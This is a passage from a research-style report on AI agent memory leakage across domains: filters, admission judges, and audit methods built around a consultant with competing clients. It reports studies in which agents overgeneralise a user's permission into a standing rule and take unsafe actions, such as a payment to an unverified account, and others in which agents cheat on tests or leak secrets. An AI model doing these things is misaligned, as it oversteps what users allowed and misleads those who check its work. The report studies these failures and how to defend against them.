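Both benchmarks supply ready-made memories, but an agent that writes its own can also lose the limits of what the user said. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied this with five Claude models and GPT-5.6. A user asked an agent to do a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file, and told it not to keep asking for confirmation. The agent wrote a note for later sessions. In a new session with that note loaded, it faced a simulated high-stakes task, where looking at the situation would have shown a reason to check first.

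Without a note in the context, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took the unsafe action in under 1% of episodes. With a note, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from coding chores, but the models acted unsafely about as often in everyday tasks. On tasks that called for asking the user first, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely in 79% of everyday episodes and 81% of coding episodes. In one example, a note from a clean-up led an agent to send a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

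The error can enter when an agent writes a note or when it acts on one. The note may cover more situations than the original conversation did. A model judge found that 93.0% of 599 notes were broader than the user's instruction, and "go ahead, no need to check with me" typically became a standing rule. The agent may also act on a note in a situation that the note doesn't cover. Liang and colleagues tested this by loading the raw transcript, which keeps every detail of the original task, instead of a note. Transcripts usually did less harm than notes, but they still led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 to act unsafely in 10% to 60% of episodes.

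The consultant might similarly say "just send it, no need to check" about reminders to Alder's accounts team. The assistant saves this as a general rule and later emails a draft to Birch without asking. If the software had labelled the note with Alder's domain, an item check could have kept it out of work for Birch. A label by subject area would be too coarse, since the dangerous coding tasks in the experiment belonged to the same subject as the harmless chores. Permissions need the narrowest domain available, which is often a single task.

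Notes from another domain sometimes changed the behavior of stronger models too. In a separate experiment, agents repaired out-of-date software tests, which was the right thing to do, and took notes. They then worked on coding problems whose tests contradicted the specification, so the only way to pass was to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 cheated in 29% of cases without notes and 74% with them, while Claude Fable 5 went only from 18% to 19%. But after a user complained that feedback had been too soft, Fable 5's notes led it to claim flaws in 54% of sound arguments, compared with at most 4% without notes.

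Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out harm, and almost all the models come from one family, so the size of the effects is a poor guide to daily use. The more useful finding is that no message in the original conversations was malicious, so a filter for harmful content would have let every memory through.

### Instructions, filters and headings

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several on five models. Telling a model to ignore memories unless they are "strictly necessary to answer correctly" reduced leakage but also suppressed helpful uses. An optimizer given examples of failures wrote a prompt that balanced the two better. It made the model sort memories into directly relevant, contextually relevant and irrelevant ones. In CIMemories, stricter privacy instructions likewise reduced GPT-5's violations but also its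 completeness.

Liu and Ding found that leaving out low-influence memories worked better overall than only telling the model how to treat them. On the 200 leakage questions, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro every memory with a note on how much it should influence the answer, and told the model to acknowledge such memories without adopting them. It still failed 42.5% of the questions. When they kept the same notes and prompt but left out memories that scored below 0.5 for influence, the failure rate fell to 25.0%. The change fixed 59 answers but spoiled 24.

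Another option is to admit only memories close enough in meaning to the request. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, compared that with keeping every memory but sorting them under headings in the context. A classifier model assigns each memory to one of eleven categories, such as health, finance or schedule. In a second version, the classifier may add headings, such as "family". The researchers tested seven models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on PersistBench. The table shows their results beside those for the filters that Pulipaka and colleagues tried.

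| Control | Tested by | Leakage (%) | Failed to use a helpful memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity threshold of 0.6 | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50 → 0 | 20 → 97 |
| Similarity threshold of 0.5 | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2 → 24.4 | 23.3 → 71.3 |
| Second model picks the memories | Pulipaka and colleagues | 50 → 31 | 19 → 27 |
| Fixed headings | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2 → about 50.5 | 23.3 → 24.4 |
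| Headings the classifier can add to | Hannoon and colleagues | 56.2 → about 47.4 | 23.3 → 20.7 |

The similarity threshold prevents leakage mainly by keeping memories out of the context, including helpful ones. At 0.6, almost no helpful memories got through, and the assistant failed 97% of the questions that needed them. Similarity is also the wrong test for some memories. *HUSH-Bench* (2026) covers sensitive memories that are relevant to the request, although nothing in the request invites the assistant to mention them. A threshold would let those through first, along with A1 and B1.

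Fixed headings made the models miss helpful memories slightly more often, but flexible headings made them miss fewer and reduced leakage on all seven models. Leakage fell from 69.0% to 55.0% on DeepSeek V3.2 and from 58.5% to 48.0% on GLM-4.7. The average improvement was 8.8 points, but the models still failed almost half of the questions. Liu and Ding tested grouping alone on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using the benchmark's own domain labels, and did not detect a significant improvement. Hannoon and colleagues found that headings work best when the memory and the question each clearly belong to one domain, and fail when a memory spans several. Headings are a simple addition worth making, but labeling the lists "Alder" and "Birch" would still leave both clients' plans in the same context.

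*Memadapter* (2026) describes a way to change how models use retrieved memories. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method reduced PersistBench leakage for four of five memory systems. For the fifth, LightMem, leakage stayed the same or rose slightly. The effect on helpful memories varied by system.

### Deciding what to admit, one memory at a time

Liu and Ding's main proposal goes further than any of these because it removes memories instead of asking the model to handle them well. A judging model describes all the recalled memories in one call, and fixed code decides which to admit. One version judges whole memories and, when the judgment is uncertain, keeps constraints and current preferences but drops beliefs and unverified claims. The other first splits each memory into parts. For example, it splits "I prefer brand A because its battery lasts longest" into a preference, which the answer may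 respect, and a claim about batteries, which the answer should not treat as established.

On PersistBench leakage, the second version of the method cut the failure rate from 44.0% to 14.5% for Qwen3.7-Max and from 37.0% to 22.5% for Kimi-K2.6. MiniMax-M3's rate fell from 9.5% to 4.0%, a change too small to remain significant after the statistical correction. The method did not help GPT-OSS-120B, the model that leaked most, whose rate rose from 64.0% to 70.0%.

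The broader test used four tasks with 300 questions each, all about stored preferences, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the answers.

| Failure | All recalled memories inserted (%) | Whole memories judged (%) | Parts judged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A preference distorts a factual answer | 45.2 | 23.7 | 20.4 |
| A preference applies outside its scope | 33.3 | 27.0 | 25.3 |
| A memory overrides evidence in the question | 91.7 | 85.0 | 84.0 |
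| A suitable preference goes unused | 14.7 | 22.3 | 20.0 |
| All four together | 46.2 | 39.5 | 37.4 |

The overall failure rate fell by 6.7 and 8.8 points. The largest gains came on factual questions, where the software could drop opinions irrelevant to the truth. A simpler filter that compared memories with the request did not help on those questions (45.5%), but it kept preferences within their scope about as well (22.7%).

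Both versions made the assistant more likely to ignore a preference it should have used, as the fourth row shows. Before collecting the data, Liu and Ding set two conditions for success: overall failures had to fall by at least 10 points, and no task could lose more than 3 points of accuracy. The version that judges parts met neither condition. It reduced overall failures by 8.8 points and lost 6.0 points of accuracy on using preferences. Liu and Ding describe preserving helpful memories as an unresolved problem.

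The third row shows that wording does little to stop a model from following a misleading memory once it is in the context. Liu and Ding also tried two ways of labelling the admitted memories, and the model still followed the memory against the evidence in more than 82% of cases, though it never did so when it had no memories.

The judge sees all the memories at once, but the code decides on each one separately, so the code can't enforce the consultant's rule. Adding a rule to that code that checks the memories as a set would come too late, because the judging call would already have received both clients' plans in one context. Software that needs this kind of judgment should first use the labels to check the memories as a set, then send the judge only those that pass.

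### Trusting the model or keeping the memory out

The strongest reason to keep a memory out of the context is that the model can use it without repeating it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its harmless answers still carry some information about the secret. It also reports that a trained attacker extracted full US Social Security numbers from agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This matters to the consultant even without an attacker. With Birch's plan in the context, a note for Alder might recommend waiting until April to raise prices without ever mentioning Birch, and a search of the note for Birch's figures would not catch it.

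Excluding memories also makes an assistant less useful, though. In Liu and Ding's test without memories, the assistant used a suitable preference in 2.0% of cases, against 80.7% in one version of their design. Even partial exclusion loses connections that nobody thought to list. For example, a food allergy is health information, but an assistant booking a business lunch should know about it. The gains in *MemoryCD* also depended on using memories from another domain, as when reviews of electronics helped to predict opinions of kitchen products. A person who sets up filters can't foresee every such case, but a good model can often recognize one when it comes up.

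That argument is persuasive when the domains are areas of one person's life. The boundaries between them are vague, most mistakes are awkward rather than disastrous, and the best models in PersistBench made few mistakes. In that case it makes sense to give a well-tested model most of the memories, add headings, and leave out only the few that would do serious damage in the wrong message.

It doesn't carry over to Alder and Birch. The contracts forbid the connection that a good model would find, and putting both plans in the context already breaches them.

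## Testing whether prohibited combinations still get through

Putting both plans in one context already breaches the contracts, so an auditor has to examine the context as well as the finished note. An audit of the consultant's assistant could follow these steps.

1. Write the policy as a list of prohibited sets, and list every route by which text can reach the model.
2. Set up a test store with invented clients, and plant marked memories in each domain.
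3. Write requests that make both sides of each prohibited set relevant.
4. Run the requests with the set-level check switched off, and confirm that prohibited contexts appear.
5. Switch the check on, run the requests again, save the exact text of every model call, and count the prohibited contexts.
6. Search the answers for information from the wrong domain.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 as the store grows.
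8. Measure how much useful work the check prevents on permitted requests.

The test needs invented clients because step 4 deliberately brings both sides of each set together, and doing that with the real store would breach the contracts. Step 4 also shows whether the requests can reveal a failure. If no prohibited context appears with the check off, a clean result with it on doesn't show that the check works.

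### Inspecting the context before the answer

The software should save each request when sending it to the model. Liu captures the context at this point, so the test examines the text the model receives. Each retry needs its own record because the software may reassemble the context. Liu counts every retry as a new call.

The auditor then uses the planted markers to identify which domains each saved context contains. The audit can't rely on the assistant's own labels, because if the assistant has filed a Birch memory under Alder, a check that uses the label will miss the error, and so will the audit.

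An audit that covers only final answers can miss most leaks. In *AgentLeak*, El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026) ran 1,000 tasks on five models, with one agent delegating work to another. In 41.7% of 4,979 runs, the final answer was clean, but a message between the agents or their shared memory contained private data that the task didn't need. The paper's abstract describes this as 41.7% of violations, but it is a share of all runs. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, checking only the answers would have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked. In a smaller set of tests, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, while leaks in messages and memory stayed at 31%. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may share less, but a filter on answers can't change what the agents have already written to each other.

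Yang and colleagues found the same kind of gap on their MemJoin benchmark. They had a separate model delete or block private statements in the answers. With the memory system A-Mem, disclosure fell from 13.9% of cases to zero, and task completion rose from 20.1% to 27.8%, with most of the gain on tasks that rewarded leaving private details out. The contexts were unchanged and all still contained the sensitive service, place and date.

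Checking the store and the context separately helps explain Mem0's low disclosure rate. Its store held all three facts in 99.7% of trials, but its search delivered them to the model in only 64.8%. When the whole store went into the context, disclosure rose from 9.4% to 14.6%. Part of Mem0's apparent safety therefore came from incomplete search, and could disappear if a later upgrade improves the search.

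The answers still need checking. If an answer contains Birch's planted price but the saved context doesn't, the recording has missed a route.

### Planting memories and writing requests

A planted memory should be easy to recognise and otherwise ordinary. The auditor could store "Alder will raise its carton prices by 6.37% on 9 February" and "Birch will hold its carton prices until 17 April". The unusual figures and dates are easy to find in a long context. Each memory should also make sense by itself. Hannoon and colleagues avoided CIMemories in their main experiments because a memory might say "she" when only an earlier one showed who she was.

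Exact text search works well for memories that the software copies word for word, but poorly for text that a model has rewritten. El Yagoubi and colleagues found only 8% of the leaks in 1,000 labelled passages by searching for unique marker strings. Adding patterns for things like card numbers raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as judge raised it to 93%. An auditor therefore needs a language model to judge answers and summaries, and a person should check a sample of its verdicts.

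The requests should resemble ordinary work. "Draft next quarter's pricing note" is a good test because it names no client. The auditor should try several wordings, because similarity search may return different memories for each one. The auditor should also confirm that each planted memory enters a context when the memory it must not be combined with is absent. Otherwise, a system that always blocks Birch would appear to enforce the rule.

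### Testing every route into the context

A check on search says nothing about the other routes, as the fault in MemClaw's direct fetches showed.

| Route | A test for Alder and Birch |
|---|---|
| Search | Ask for a pricing note without naming a client |
| Lookup by identifier | With an Alder memory in the context, have the agent fetch a Birch memory using its own key |
| Summaries | Run the summarising job on notes from both clients, then look for either client's figures in the practice's memories |
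| Graph entries | Ask for everything the store knows about cartons |
| Tool results | Put a Birch email in the test mailbox and ask for Alder's note |
| Earlier turns | Discuss Alder, then ask for Birch's note in the same conversation, both before and after compaction |

Graph entries need their own test because they can reveal facts without repeating any source text. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that graph-search systems leaked less of the original documents than plain search did, but more names and relationships. One graph-search system leaked 72.8% of the relationships in a healthcare dataset under a general attack. An auditor who searched only for the planted sentence would miss an entry linking Birch to "prices unchanged until April".

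The two sides can also arrive by different routes, such as Alder's plan by email and Birch's through a search. With six routes for each side, every pair of clients has 36 combinations of routes to test. Some tests must also run over several sessions. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) points out that benchmarks that reset the agent's context between tasks can't detect leaks from one session to another.

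### Repeating the tests as the store grows

A system that passes with 50 memories may fail with 5,000, because a larger store contains more summaries and gives search more similar memories to choose from. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu et al., 2026) introduces the trigger-probe protocol, which measures this without an attacker.

Counting failures over time doesn't show whether memory caused them. In one experiment, an agent ran on 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, covering the 20 months to August 2001, as the company approached collapse. Unsafe answers accumulated with and without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

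The protocol therefore keeps the questions fixed and changes only the memory. The experimenters empty the store, replay the first ℓ interactions, and put the same set of requests, called probes, to the agent. Its memory is read-only during the probes, so the test doesn't alter the store. They then repeat this with a larger ℓ, and also run every probe on the same model without memory. The measure is

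q(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation / all probes

A violation counts as memory-induced if a judge model finds the answer unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content matches something in the retrieved memories.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory designs on invented emails for a medical practice and a university registrar, and on Enron mailboxes. They ran 40 probes every 200 interactions. Prohibited combinations usually got through more often as interactions accumulated. On the invented emails, the rate reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched the whole history by meaning, while it stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a design that kept only recent items. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower, at 5% to 15%, but followed the same pattern. Shuffling the interactions did not remove the rise, so the amount of stored material mattered more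 than its order.

Summaries caused some of the failures. In one case, two emails gave severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees, and the memory system summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure neither email supported.

These rates are much too high to use as estimates for ordinary work, because the probes included only requests that had caused a violation in a pilot run and the judge raised many false alarms. In a sample of 855 pairs of answers, the judge reported 161 memory-induced violations. A human annotator confirmed 81 of them and found none that the judge had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the false alarms don't depend on the size of the store and so can't produce the upward trend. That is plausible for most of them, but a judge that mistakes a person's own records for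 someone else's may do so more often as the records multiply.

In a second experiment, agents worked inside a user's computer on OpenClaw and a similar platform, SecLaw. The experimenters planted unique strings in files of passwords and keys, then searched for them in the agents' replies, the files the agents wrote and the logs of their tool calls, so they needed no judge to detect violations. With 20 probes and up to 20,000 tokens of harmless notes in memory, the violation rate rose in all seven combinations of model and platform. GPT-5.4's rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw, so the software around a model needs testing as well as the model.

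For the consultant, the auditor should count prohibited contexts instead of unsafe answers and plot that count against the size of the memory store. If the check is correct, the count should stay at zero as the store grows. The auditor should also include the run without memory, because any prohibited combination that appears there came from tool results or the conversation.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that predicts violations from the request and the retrieved memories, before the model answers. It caught 97% of violations on the medical emails and 98% on the registrar's, though with many false alarms. The cause of a violation was usually visible in the context, which supports checking the context before the model answers.

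### MemRiskBench's leakage tests

*MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) tests for five memory risks, such as outdated facts and forgotten instructions, using 120 scripted episodes, 24 for each risk. One of the risks is cross-scope leakage, in which a memory from one user or scope appears where it isn't authorised. A program records each episode and then applies fixed checks to the text, the tool calls and the memories used, without a judge model.

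| Model | Leakage episodes passed, of 24 | All episodes passed, of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 | 81 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9 | 87 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 89 |

Leakage was the hardest category for every model, and an overall score would hide this. The smallest model passed 59% of all episodes but only 4% of the leakage episodes. The paper's abstract gives 4% as an example of a leak rate, but in the results it is a pass rate.

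Not all of the failures are leaks, because the default scoring also counts refusals, which may be the safe response when a request calls for someone else's data. Jiang and colleagues include a second scoring method that accepts refusals, but the paper doesn't report its full results. They also corrected their answer key after finding that 20 episodes expected wording that no model produced, and the correction changed 39 of 600 scores. The tools were simulated, and all five models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card.

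The benchmark is a good model for an auditor who wants repeatable checks, but its leakage episodes test whether a single memory crosses a boundary. Testing the consultant's rule requires episodes in which each memory is allowed on its own and only the combination is forbidden.

### How many tests are enough

If the practice had ten clients who all competed with one another, the policy would have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 prohibited pairs. With 36 combinations of routes for each pair, that makes 1,620 cases, or 3,240 if the auditor tests both orders of arrival. A program can run most of them quickly because it can stop after assembling the context, without calling the model.

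The ten domains also form 10 × 9 × 8 / 6 = 120 triples. These need testing if the policy has rules about three domains together. Even if the policy covers only pairs, testing triples can reveal faults that appear only when three searches run at once. Testing every triple through every combination of routes takes 120 × 216 = 25,920 cases.

Coverage shows that the auditor has tried each case, but not how often a system fails when its behaviour varies. Suppose a system breaks the rule in a fraction p of contexts. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

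p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 79 | 3.7% |
| 222 | 1.3% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Even a 0.03% failure rate could matter, because an assistant that assembled 1,000 contexts a day would break the rule about twice a week. The bound also applies to the average over all the tests. If the auditor spreads 10,000 tests evenly over 45 pairs, each pair gets about 222, so the bound for any one pair rises to 1.3%.

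Two tests of Liu's audience rule, one with 79 scenarios and one with 10,000 generated histories, found no forbidden memories under the rule. The formula doesn't really apply to the first test, because Liu designed the scenarios to cover particular situations and did not draw them at random from real use. For the second test, the formula should use the 10,000 histories, not the 200,000 contexts assembled from them, because contexts from the same history are not independent.

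The 0.03% therefore applies only to histories of that kind. The zero also follows from the design, so more such tests would mostly confirm that the code still works. They would not detect the more likely causes of failure in use, such as a wrong label, a misidentified person or a route that nobody listed.

A test can also find zero leaks because of how it was set up. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026) reports no exposure between agents in 450 trials in which the system had marked every memory as private. The formula would give a bound of 0.7%, but the result only confirms that the system enforced the private setting. When Liu used 2,549 questions from three public collections, even unrestricted search never returned a forbidden memory, because the collections contained no competing memories from other audiences. Liu rightly used that test only to compare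 recall.

### Measuring what the rule costs

An agent that recalls nothing would pass every test above. An audit should therefore include permitted requests and report at least how often useful memories are blocked, tasks are completed and requests are refused.

Li and colleagues tested a medical assistant whose users shared one memory store, in which one user had planted harmful records. Isolating the users from one another stopped every attack but removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved. Their own system, SAFE-Mem, also stopped every attack and removed only 2.0%. But it did so by refusing to run the harmful code, and the agent still drafted code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the victim's questions. That is a good result for a rule about what the agent does, but under a rule about what its context may contain, every context with a planted record would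 be a failure, so the consultant shouldn't expect to lose so few harmless memories.

El Yagoubi and colleagues removed unnecessary private data from messages and shared memory in 120 tasks. Leaks there fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Most of the additional failures were in tasks where the agents had a legitimate reason to share data.

Yang and colleagues' results show why refusals need to be counted separately from disclosures. An agent without any history disclosed nothing but refused all or part of the request in 53.1% of its answers. With A-Mem, masking personal details in the memories reduced disclosure to zero, but refusals rose from 7.2% to 26.9% and task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%.

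In the consultant's case, the auditor should compare the assistant's context with the best context the rules permit. A note for Alder must leave out Birch's prices, so their absence should not count as a loss. If the same note lacks P1, the format for pricing notes, the check has blocked a useful memory. The auditor should also count how often the assistant asks which client a note is for, since a consultant who has to answer every time may switch the check off.

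### Signs of a false pass

A clean report deserves suspicion if any of these apply.

| Sign | What the test may have missed |
|---|---|
| Each test contains only one sensitive memory | Every combination |
| The test scores only answers | Memories that the model read but did not repeat |
| The system recalls little or nothing | Failures that appear once recall works |
| Results are just as clean with the check off | Everything, because the requests never brought both sides together |
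| The audit relies on the assistant's own labels | Memories filed under the wrong client |
| All tests go through search | Direct lookups, summaries, graph entries, tools and earlier turns |
| Each test starts with an empty store and a new conversation | Combinations that build up over time |
| Refusals count as successes, with no test of permitted requests | A check that blocks legitimate work |

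The auditor can test the audit by breaking the software on purpose. Liu introduced faults such as reversing the audience rule, skipping authorisation on direct lookups, and changing the context after it had passed the check. The test suite detected all 71 faults. For the consultant's assistant, the auditor could clear L after compaction, start two parallel searches with an empty L each, or drop the domain label when the assistant merges notes. If the audit still reports no prohibited contexts, it needs repair before anyone relies on its results.
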